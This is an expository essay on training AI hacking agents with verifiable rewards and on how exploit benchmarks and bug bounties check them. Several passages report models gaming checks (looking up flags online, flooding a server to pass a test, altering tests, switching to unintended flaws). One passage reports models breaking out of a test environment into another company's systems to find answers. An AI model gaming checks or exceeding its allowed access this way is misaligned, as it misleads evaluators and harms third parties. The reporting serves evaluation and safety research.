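Teams that spent more on language models did not always find more flaws. Trail of Bits (2025) notes that the top two teams spent the most on language models, and calls the models "money well-spent". But 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing and spent only about $1,100 on language models, earned the second-highest score for proving vulnerabilities. It did especially well in C, where fuzzing was already strong. It ranked low overall largely because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches.

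The period between the contests is good evidence that an automatic check isn't sufficient for rapid progress. The 2016 referee could confirm within moments that an attack had taken control of a program, which was a stricter check than the one DARPA used in 2025. But Mayhem used such checks only to search. Its engineers had to build each new ability by hand, and ForAllSecure spent thousands of hours extending Mayhem for the contest. Language models brought broad knowledge of code that nobody had to program into each system.

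The crash check also improved between the two contests. In 2016 DARPA needed purpose-built programs and a special operating system. By 2025 its organisers could use harnesses and build tools from OSS-Fuzz, which had since made the check work on real projects. They did not score five projects for which they supplied no harnesses. Some of the progress therefore came from applying the check to more software, but two contests are too few to measure how much.

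The nine years from 2016 to 2025 are a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at hacking from now on, because by 2025 language models could already make good attempts on many real programs.

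## Training AI models on flags, crashes and working exploits

Mayhem's successful attacks did not make it better at attacking the next program. But trainers can use the results of automatic checks to improve a language model, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). How much the model improves depends largely on how often it already succeeds. Published studies suggest that the new skill transfers well to similar tasks and much less well to different ones.

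### One training step

RLVR repeats a short cycle many times. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems, describes the cycle for reasoning puzzles. For a hacking task, it looks roughly like this:

1. The trainers start several identical copies of a vulnerable machine.
2. The model makes a separate attempt on each copy, typing commands and reading the output until it succeeds or runs out of turns.
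3. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the submitted string with the flag.
4. Each attempt gets a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
5. The training procedure adjusts the model to make its actions in the better attempts more likely and its actions in the worse ones less likely.

The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.

For the last step, trainers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *Pen-Strategist* (2026), for example, applies it to a model that plans penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner has authorised. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt *i* receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

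Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that two out of eight attempts capture the flag. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

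Comparing attempts at the same task adjusts for the task's difficulty. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that success scores +2.65. If seven succeed, each success scores +0.38 and the single failure scores −2.65.

In the simplest version, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a success also reinforces any pointless commands it included. This effect tends to cancel out over many attempts, because pointless commands appear in failures too. *Pentest-R1* (2025), another project on penetration testing, excludes the target machine's output from the calculation, so that the model learns only from what it wrote.

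### When almost every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with any success |
|---|---|
| 30% | 94% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

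Even a perfect check is of little use for training on a task that the model almost never completes. At a success rate of 0.1%, trainers would need about 125 groups of eight attempts, or 1,000 attempts, for each group that teaches the model anything. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mastermind* that a single attempt to reproduce a crash can take minutes and use millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

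One remedy is to start with imitation, in which trainers collect successful attempts, usually from a stronger model, and train the weaker model to reproduce them. If this raises the weaker model's success rate from 0.1% to 30%, the share of groups with at least one success rises from under 1% to 94%, and the trainers can then switch to RLVR. *Antares* (2026) uses imitation followed by RLVR to train models to locate vulnerabilities in source code.

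Trainers can also start with easier tasks. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) wrote a program that generates codebreaking exercises at three levels of difficulty. In early tests with the harder exercises, the model captured the flag so rarely that it learned to earn only the small rewards for correct formatting. The researchers therefore trained it only on the easy exercises.

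Those small rewards were a form of partial credit, the third common remedy. The model earned 1 point for the right flag, 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a properly formed request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. It could collect up to 0.8 points without solving anything, and the researchers had to add penalties for made-up answers. The model learned the format and how to run code within about 50 training steps, while its success at finding flags rose slowly throughout training.

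Partial credit can still be worth using. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three reward schemes for a very small model that answers questions by searching. Rewarding only exactly correct answers gave the worst results, even when the test counted only those. The comparison covers one model and three training runs per scheme. It doesn't involve hacking, but hacking tasks have the same problem of rare rewards.

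*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the main open gap for practitioners as partial credit that a program can verify. In hacking, a program can easily check whether a command ran, but it is much harder to check whether the command brought the attacker closer to the goal, since a file that looks useless may contain a password that matters ten steps later.

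### Teaching a small model to gain administrator rights

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination of imitation and RLVR on privilege escalation. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and has to gain administrator rights, as intruders often must after getting a foothold. To check for success, the researchers put a new random secret in a file that only the administrator can read, and an attempt succeeds if the agent gets the secret.

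They used Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

A program generated the practice machines from ten families of weakness, such as passwords left in files and scheduled tasks that an ordinary user could alter. It varied the usernames, passwords and file locations, and avoided the values used in the 12 test scenarios. Ten of those scenarios involved families that the model had practised. In another, the account could get full administrator rights just by requesting them, and the model could solve this one before training. The last required escaping from Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, and the researchers left this family out of training.

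For the imitation stage, the small model was trained on 2,000 successful attempts by a larger open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It learned best from attempts in which the larger model had not seen the solution, scoring 73.2% on unseen practice machines, compared with 65.2% when the larger model had seen it. A model that has seen the solution can skip the exploration that the small model will need.

In the RLVR stage, the model made eight attempts on each of ten machines per step. The reward was +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, with a bonus of up to 0.1 for finishing quickly and a small penalty for malformed commands. The researchers did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so with two successes in eight they would be +1.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure before the bonus.

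Each model then attempted each test scenario ten times. A round here is one reply from the model together with the commands it contains.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation and RLVR | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
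| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

The trained model cost about 83 times less per success than Claude Opus 4.7 and succeeded within five rounds more often (78.3% of the time compared with 66.7%). Training it cost an estimated $121. But the comparison with Claude makes the small model look like a better bargain than it is, because its teacher was more reliable and only about twice as expensive. The larger advantage may be that the small model runs on its owner's computer. The researchers value this because it keeps a client's data private, but it would also help an attacker, since no AI company could see or refuse the requests.

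Imitation produced most of the improvement. RLVR then cut the failures from 25 in 120 runs to eight. The automatic check contributed to both stages, because the researchers also used it to select successful attempts for imitation.

All eight remaining failures were on the Docker scenario, which the trained model solved in two of ten runs. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model without this training, solved it every time. The small model had learned to find the kinds of weakness it had practised, even on new machines, but the training helped little with a kind it had not practised. Only one family was withheld from training, which is too few to show how general this pattern is.

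Every machine in the test also had a weakness, so the model never had to recognise that a machine was secure and stop. The reward did not depend on how noticeable the attack was. In an earlier study, a professional penetration tester solved about 75% of the same scenarios, but had roughly five minutes for each, so the figures do not show that the model is better than a professional.

Success on unseen practice machines peaked within the first 400 of 1,000 training steps and then declined, while success on the training machines stayed high. The decline was worst when the researchers added a bonus for using fewer rounds. With the bonus, success fell from 90% to 75%, and the model often tried familiar exploits before looking for any sign that they would work. This habit works when the practice machines repeat the same ten kinds of weakness.

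### Training on flags and crashes

Capture-the-flag exercises cover a wider range of skills. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 public exercises into working practice systems. An expert can need an hour to set up one exercise, but their automated method took half a second on average. They let two open models attempt the exercises, kept 486 of the solutions that captured a flag, and trained smaller models to imitate those solutions, without using RLVR.

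Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved on three sets of exercises that it had not practised:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school level) | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (professional level) | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All exercises together | 22.0% | 31.9% |

This is good evidence of transfer between exercises, though the trained model still failed most of the harder ones. The smaller models gained less, about 5.6 percentage points each.

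A related project casts some doubt on how much the flag check contributed. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained the same family of models without running any target systems, so its example solutions never had to capture a real flag. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.4% on the same tests, slightly above CTF-Dojo's 31.9%, but it needed 9,464 examples, nearly 20 times as many. The flag check probably allowed CTF-Dojo to train on far fewer examples, though other differences between the projects may also have contributed.

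Muzsai and colleagues used RLVR and got a large improvement on their own exercises. After training, their model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved about 88% of the easy codebreaking exercises at least once in eight tries. The paper gives the starting rate as 35% in one place and 10% in another. The model improved much less on picoCTF, a broader set of exercises. The versions trained with hints rose about ten points to 18%, while the version trained without hints gained only one point. The agent could not properly process the files attached to 95 of the 120 picoCTF exercises, which limited how much any version could improve.

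Du and colleagues trained on crashes instead of flags. They used CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known bugs. For each bug, an agent has to write an input that triggers the right crash. In their system, a planner writes a short strategy and a separate model carries it out. They trained only the planner, first by imitation and then with GRPO, giving partial credit for reaching milestones. Capable models tended to repeat one idea, so each of the eight attempts in a group began from a different suggestion about where the bug might be.

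On 200 tasks that the planner had not seen, with GPT-5.5 carrying out the plans, the success rates were:

- 23.5% with one attempt and no planner
- 63.0% with eight independent attempts
- 77.0% with up to eight attempts in a row, each using notes from earlier failures
- 84.5% with the trained planner as well

Most of the gain therefore came from retrying and using the check's feedback, and training added the last 7.5 points. A single attempt with the crash report and the developers' fix succeeded only 60% of the time, so feedback from failed attempts helped more than extra information at the start. The same planner also improved other models, raising GPT-5.4 mini from 45% to 60% and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, from 58.5% to 71%, but all the tasks were still crash reproduction.

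Commercial training uses far more material than these studies. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RLVR on crash reproduction, with tens of thousands of bugs available from OSS-Fuzz. Bugcrowd supplies AI companies with environments for finding, triggering, exploiting and repairing flaws, but its public description of them gives no before-and-after results.

### Grading the steps from a crash to a full exploit

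*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far models get in turning a crash into a full exploit on 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8 has a sandbox meant to confine memory errors to one region so that an attacker cannot reach the rest of the program.

The benchmark groups its 16 capabilities into five tiers, from tier 5 at the bottom to tier 1 at the top. The table gives the number of bugs on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs:

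| Tier | What the agent has to demonstrate | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | It can manipulate memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | It can get information or access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
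| 1 | It can run code of its own | 18 | 0 | 0 |

To confirm that an agent can read memory, the grader hides a random number and checks whether the agent's program returns it. The grader repeats the test three times with new values, and the program must pass every time, so a lucky guess or a memorised location isn't enough.

Grading by tier shows differences between models that a test for crashes would miss. GPT-5.5 triggered almost three-quarters as many bugs as Mythos Preview, but got past the sandbox on only two, while Mythos Preview did so on 21. Reaching the upper tiers also took most of the work. When Mythos Preview succeeded fully, it could usually read and write memory inside the sandbox by turn 60, but needed between 110 and 200 turns to run its own code. An average run cost $204. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which studies long exploitation tasks, separately reports the share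 of runs that reach the top two tiers, because several public models had stalled just below them.

Agents in ExploitBench receive a description of the bug and the code that fixed it, so the scores measure how well agents turn a known flaw into an exploit, not whether they could have found the flaw.

A graded check can give partial credit during training. Suppose eight attempts all fail to run their own code, but five demonstrate three capabilities each, two demonstrate five each, and one demonstrates nine. A check that accepts only full exploits gives every attempt zero, so the model learns nothing. If the reward is the number of capabilities, the advantages are about −0.63, +0.38 and +2.39, and the update favours the attempt that got furthest.

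Building such checks takes expert work. Lee and Brumley added about 1,000 lines of code to V8, and a different engine would need its own version of some checks. The tiers also suit some flaws better than others. Bugs in V8's compiler make it produce wrong instructions and rarely cause a crash, so an agent can understand such a bug well and still get no credit for triggering it.

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, covers more software but gives no partial credit. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to exploit it. A second model then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. In a sample of 58 successful attempts, GPT-5.5's verdicts matched the experts' every time and Opus 4.6's matched on 56.

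With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks through the intended flaw, GPT-5.5 completed 120 and GPT-5.4 completed 54. No other model completed more than 15. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with defences on, and the totals fell to 45 for Mythos Preview, 21 for GPT-5.5 and three for GPT-5.4. They didn't retest the failed tasks, but those would probably have added little, since defences make exploitation harder.

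GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos Preview on the kernel, with 22 successes to 12, so the ranking depends partly on the target. Both benchmarks' results were published in May 2026, and newer models may score considerably higher.

### New ability or better reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before, or mainly makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, most of which comes from mathematics and code.

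The argument that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable relies on giving the original model more tries. Suppose the original solves a problem 10% of the time and the trained model solves it 60% of the time. With 50 tries each, the original has a 99.5% chance of at least one success, and the difference almost disappears. Tu and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern, along with theoretical work suggesting that RLVR removes more solutions from a model's range than it adds. In their own comparisons, several widely cited gains shrank or vanished when both models had the same number of tries and the test problems had not leaked into the training data.

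In other studies, however, trained models found solutions that the original model did not produce even with many tries. These studies typically trained the model for longer, or gave extra reward for correct solutions that it was unlikely to produce. Tu and colleagues conclude that careful training can broaden what a model can do, but that claims of improved reasoning should remain provisional without better controls.

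The hacking studies don't settle whether RLVR teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The Docker result fits the reliability view, because RLVR helped least with the weakness that the model had never practised. In the codebreaking study, the trained model solved far more exercises within eight tries, which may partly reflect new ability. But much of what it learned was to use a skill it already had, since the untrained model often wrote a correct program and then invented an answer instead of running it.

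Extra attempts alone may not make up for a weaker model. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour and finished with 16 successful exploits, while Mythos Preview reached 204. The two models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the result does not show what caused the gap.

How much the dispute matters to an attacker depends on the task. An attacker working offline can buy extra attempts, so better reliability mostly saves money. On a live network, reliability can determine whether the attack works at all. In the earlier invented example, a 1% success rate per attempt gave the intruder about a 17% chance of succeeding before the defenders noticed. If training raised the success rate per attempt to 20%, the overall chance would rise to about 83%, even if the model had learned nothing new.

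Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If an attack has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, the whole attack works about once in 70,000 tries. If training raises the success rate to 98% per step, the attack works more than a third of the time, even though the model could already perform every step before the training.

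## Where the checks go wrong

Training on checked results works only if the check passes the right attempts. A pass on a hacking check shows only that something happened, such as a crash, while trainers usually want the model to have used a particular skill to make it happen. The checks still look unusually trustworthy, because a string either matches the flag or doesn't. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, had to deal with the gap between result and skill when it trained its MiMo-V2.6 models to reproduce bugs from OSS-Fuzz. Cyber tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning, but each training step involved about 25,000 attempts, so that share would come to roughly 1,000 hacking attempts per step.

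### Finding the right crash

In these tasks the model gets a project's source code, the compiled program and a description of one known bug, and has to write an input that triggers that bug. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, complex C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a check that accepted any crash would often reward inputs that trigger the wrong bug.

The CyberGym benchmark deals with this by comparing two versions of the program. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, run each input on the version just before the developers fixed the bug and on the version just after. The input passes if it crashes the old version and not the new one. This comparison can go wrong in two ways:

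- The developers' fix may be incomplete. A correct input then crashes both versions, and the check rejects it. Wang, Shi and colleagues found 18 incomplete fixes this way and replaced the faulty "fixed" versions in the benchmark.
- The fix may come bundled with unrelated changes. An input that triggers some other bug may then crash only the old version, and the check accepts it.

Xiaomi rejected the method for these reasons. The second fault should be rare for most bugs, because the median fix in CyberGym changes seven lines in one file, but the largest fix changes thousands of lines.

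The comparison also rejects inputs that trigger a different bug present in both versions. That is correct if the task is to reproduce a particular bug, but some of the rejected inputs are valuable. CyberGym's agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed versions, and 35 of them still crashed the latest versions. Those 35 led to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

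Xiaomi's own check reads the sanitizer's crash report and accepts an input only if the type of memory error and the function where the crash occurred both match the report for the original bug. Because it only compares text, the check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same report.

A consistent verdict can still be wrong. Suppose one function miscalculates a length, which makes one of two other functions overflow, depending on the input. If Xiaomi's rule expects the overflow in one of them, it rejects an input that overflows the other, even though that input triggers the right bug. The rule would also accept the wrong bug if a large function contained two separate overflows. Xiaomi argues for its rule but gives no error rates for it or for CyberGym's method, so it is hard to know whether the rule is more accurate or only more consistent.

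The rule also makes the task easier, because a fair match requires Xiaomi to tell the model which error to cause and in which function. Brumley objects to such hints because a single function may fit entirely in the model's context window, which makes the task much narrower than searching a whole program. Xiaomi says CyberGym has the opposite fault, with descriptions that are often too broad or wrong, though Wang, Shi and colleagues checked 300 by hand and found that 96% met their standard. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer benchmark, requires agents to find flaws as well as trigger and repair them. Its 920 cases have a median of about 613,000 lines of code.

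### When false passes outnumber real ones

A check with a low error rate can still reward mostly failures if real successes are rare. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the check accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and 980 fail, and the check passes 49 of the failures. So 49 of the 69 rewarded attempts, or about 71%, are failures.

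If p is the true success rate and f is the share of failures that the check accepts, and the check never rejects a real success, the false share of rewarded attempts is f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)). It changes quickly with p:

| True success rate | False share if the check accepts 5% of failures | False share if it accepts 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 4% |
| 2% | 71% | 20% |
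| 0.1% | 98% | 83% |

The hardest tasks therefore need the most accurate checks, and those are also the tasks where a model has the most left to learn.

Training can tolerate many false passes if they are random. Each false pass reinforces whatever that attempt happened to do, which varies, so the effects mostly cancel over many attempts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this by deliberately making some verdicts wrong while training a model on coding tasks. The model's average test score peaked at 0.892 out of 1 with 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, and still reached 0.869 with 30% wrong in each direction.

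These numbers are less reassuring for hard hacking tasks. When the check failed half the correct attempts and passed half the incorrect ones, it was no better than a coin toss, yet the model still reached 0.781. The model evidently needed little help from the check to do most of these tasks, which puts it near the top row of the table. The results for nearly every setting also come from a single training run.

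Errors do more damage when the same trick causes them every time. If all 49 false passes in the example came from one shortcut, training would reinforce that shortcut about two and a half times as much as the real solutions. The model would then use it more often and collect more false rewards. A model can repeatedly exploit most of the known faults in hacking checks in this way.

### The easiest bug, over and over

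Brumley warns that rewarding any crash lets a model keep triggering the easiest bug. Trainers can't easily avoid this by building programs with only one flaw. He says half of the programs written for the Cyber Grand Challenge turned out to contain vulnerabilities their makers didn't know about.

Brumley would instead ask the model to audit the whole program and submit an input for every bug it finds. The grader runs each input, discards those that trigger nothing, and groups the rest by bug. Any real bug the trainers hadn't known about goes onto the list of right answers. The model earns a higher score for finding a larger share of the list and loses points for submissions that don't work. Brumley would not tell the model how many bugs to expect, or even that there are any, since a real auditor wouldn't know.

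Grouping the inputs is the difficult part. In an open-ended search with CyberGym's tools, GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities by hand. Counting crashes would have overstated the number of vulnerabilities it found by a factor of about two and a half. Brumley's grader groups crashes by the chain of functions that led to each one, so it can make the same kind of mistake as Xiaomi's rule when one bug crashes a program in two places.

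Flags do not solve this problem either. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 departed from the intended flaw even more often than Mythos Preview, using it for only 120 of its 210 flags. Wang, Schiller and colleagues read some of the other attempts and found that, most often, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Occasionally it decided the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for a new one.

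### Crashes that lead nowhere

A crash may also be impossible to exploit, and that is hard to prove. Most ExploitGym tasks have no known exploit, so when a model fails, it may lack the skill or the task may be impossible.

A flaw that looks harmless can still be exploitable. One ExploitGym task involved a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine that crashed only a version built for developers, while the ordinary version reported a harmless error. GPT-5.4 still found a way to run its own code through the bug, although it could no longer do so once the researchers turned the engine's main defences back on. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Some of those judgments may have been right, but a check that tests only for a flag gives no credit for them.

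Impossible tasks are dangerous as well as wasteful, because every rewarded attempt on them must be false, so training can reinforce only cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's models broke out of their test environment while taking ExploitGym and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, partly to look for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating, which may have contributed to the incident.

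A stricter check would not necessarily have helped. Many of the agents already had the right flag but kept going because they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether they used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

### Answers left within reach

Agents can sometimes get the flag without any hacking. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test records for cheating. On Cybench, whose exercises come from past competitions, it found three cases of GPT-5 passing by looking up a flag or a written solution online, and one case of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, doing the same. Agents also found a Cybench flag that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

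Every model CAISI examined tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but none succeeded.

CVE-Bench uses known flaws in web applications and checks the target server for a particular effect. In one task, the agent was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, which passed the check. CAISI found that several models had discovered similar loopholes, often in the same tasks.

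Sometimes a model may not need to look anything up, because it saw the flaw or its exploit during training. The check is then correct, but the result is poor evidence of skill at finding or exploiting unfamiliar flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing each model's success on bugs disclosed before and after its training data ended:

| Model | Older bugs | Newer bugs |
|---|---|---|
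| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but each model solved only four to 11 of the newer bugs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The drop for GPT-4.1 is large enough to leave some doubt. The models also date from 2025 and failed at least seven tasks in eight.

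Brumley avoids the problem in training by building exercises from newly discovered vulnerabilities. For tests on older ones, he points to exploits that used a different method from any published. In one case, his team's expert doubted that a flaw could be exploited on a common type of processor, but Mythos Preview exploited it there. This is decent evidence against simple copying, though the model may still have remembered useful facts about the flaw.

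### Without a flag

An agent that has to decide for itself whether it has succeeded makes many more mistakes. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a test of three leading models on ten websites with flaws based on real incidents. With a flag to find, the models solved nine of the ten. Without a clear sign of success, the two security companies found, agents tended to report flaws that weren't there and exaggerate the importance of minor ones. The flag also kept agents working when they might otherwise have stopped after a partial success. (One agent got its flag from a database that the testers had exposed by mistake.)

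Dolan-Gavitt (2025) writes in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that agents still produce false reports when they can run commands to confirm their own findings. Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, which builds AI hacking agents. Mozilla did succeed with test cases, but there a sanitizer could confirm the memory errors, so the model did not have to interpret the result itself.

A second model can act as judge, but Xiaomi chose not to use one for its cyber rewards because the same input could get different verdicts in different runs. If the errors are random, this may be one of the milder faults a check can have. A judge that always accepted the same plausible but false account would do more harm, because the model being trained could learn to produce it. Xiaomi does use model judges to grade ordinary coding work, where a simple text comparison would not be enough.

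ExploitGym's judges, which decide whether an exploit used the intended flaw, are fairly accurate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 agreed on 294 of 313 exploits, and people settled the rest. In the sample that experts labelled, Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used another flaw. Only a Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's runs. At the same error rate, about five of that model's 157 successes would be mistakes, so it would still rank first. But these judges assess only attempts that have already captured a flag, so their task is much easier than deciding from a written report whether a flaw is real.

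### How much engineering can fix

Many of these faults have known remedies. Trainers can cut off internet access, generate a new flag for each attempt and keep the grader where the agent can't alter it. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench does this thoroughly. The agent can modify its own copy of the target freely, but the grader runs the finished exploit on an untouched copy. The results travel through a separate channel, so an exploit can't pass by printing the expected answer. The agent learns only which capabilities it has demonstrated.

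Closing loopholes takes repeated work, because trainers often learn about a loophole only after a model has used it. On ordinary coding tasks, Xiaomi's models had been looking up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. Xiaomi removed leftover solutions and blocked network access, then had an AI agent look for other ways to cheat. The agent kept finding new ones through several rounds of repairs, until it found none.

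Xiaomi also monitored the training and cancelled the reward for any attempt it confirmed as cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. Such a rate would do little harm on tasks that a model usually solves, but on a task with a 2% success rate, there could be as many cheating attempts as real successes. Xiaomi's figures on cheating do not cover its cyber tasks, where the shortcuts would be different. For instance, an agent with internet access might find a published input that triggers an old bug, and that input would pass both Xiaomi's check and CyberGym's.

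Ordinary software work has many of the same problems. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites METR's findings that models altered tests or scoring code during software evaluations. In CAISI's records, o4-mini passed five of 498 coding tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the problem, for example by disabling the part of the program that reported the error. On CVE-Bench, at least three of 15 hacking tasks had loopholes that several models found. The samples are too small and too different for a firm comparison, but they provide no evidence that hacking tasks are harder to cheat on than coding tasks.

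Well-built hacking checks have an advantage over tests of software changes. One working exploit proves that an attack is possible, but a software change has to work for every input, and tests can try only some of them. That is why some patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws passed every automatic check but failed human review. A sanitizer's report of a memory error rarely needs a person to confirm it.

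Shortcuts also have different consequences in coding and hacking. Code that passes the tests without solving the problem is of little use. A model that ignores the assigned flaw and gets in through an easier one has still broken into the system, and training that rewards this may produce a better attacker, even if the benchmark score misrepresents what the model learned. But looking up a flag online teaches a model almost nothing that would help it break into a real network.

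## Bug bounties and maintainers as outside judges

Bug bounties are a useful test of AI agents because an agent can't look up a flaw that nobody has found yet. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in an organisation's software or websites. The organisation's own people decide whether each report is right. AI systems now write or help with many of these reports, so company security teams and open-source programmers have become judges of AI hacking skill.

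### From report to payment

Details vary, but a successful report usually goes through six steps:

1. The finder submits an explanation of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.
2. Somebody at the organisation follows those steps to see whether the flaw is real.
3. They check whether anyone has already reported it, since usually only the first finder gets paid.
4. They rate its severity, for example as low, medium, high or critical.
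5. Developers fix the flaw.
6. The organisation pays a reward, which is usually larger for more severe flaws.

Reports are often unclear or incomplete, and *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that settling one can take weeks or months of correspondence. The maintainers of curl, a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet, work faster. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, says somebody usually replies within an hour. But assessing a report takes from hours to several days, and usually occupies several of the security team's seven members.

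A bug bounty is a slow and expensive way to check findings, but it is fairly accurate because the judges know the software. It is also hard to cheat. A false report can waste the judges' time, but it is unlikely to earn a reward if they have to reproduce the flaw themselves. The severity rating also ranks the findings, which a flag can't do.

Bounties are strong evidence of real-world skill because the targets are products in use and nobody planted the flaws. They mostly show skill at breaking in, since bounty hunters normally stop once they have proved the flaw. Bounties supply far too few verdicts for training. One training step for Xiaomi's models involved roughly 1,000 hacking attempts. In May 2026 curl was receiving slightly more than one report a day, and at that rate its maintainers would need more than two years to judge 1,000 reports.

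### XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard

In 2025 an AI system built by XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where many organisations run their bounties. By August XBOW (2025) was reporting that the system ranked first worldwide. The targets were live systems, and the AI could not see their source code.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* puts the number of reports at nearly 1,060 and breaks most of them down by status:

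| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Accepted and fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" (noted, but not accepted as a flaw to fix) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The organisations had therefore accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had decided on, or 49%. Another 23% were duplicates, most of which were probably real flaws. XBOW also writes that the organisations confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but this doesn't fit its own figures. Many of the "informative" reports conflicted with a programme's rules, such as a ban on reporting flaws in other companies' software.

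In the last 90 days of that period, the organisations rated 54 of XBOW's findings critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. The flaws included ways to run code on a server, read private files, alter database queries and make a visitor's browser run an attacker's script. A program can check many of these effects. For the browser flaw, for example, XBOW has an automated browser visit the page and tests whether the script ran. XBOW uses a language model for some other checks, but in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Dolan-Gavitt credits the system's success to the checks that don't rely on one.

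XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, explains in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that people chose the targets and sometimes supplied login details. They also reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne requires for AI reports. The 49% acceptance rate therefore applies to findings that had passed human review, and the system's own error rate could be higher.

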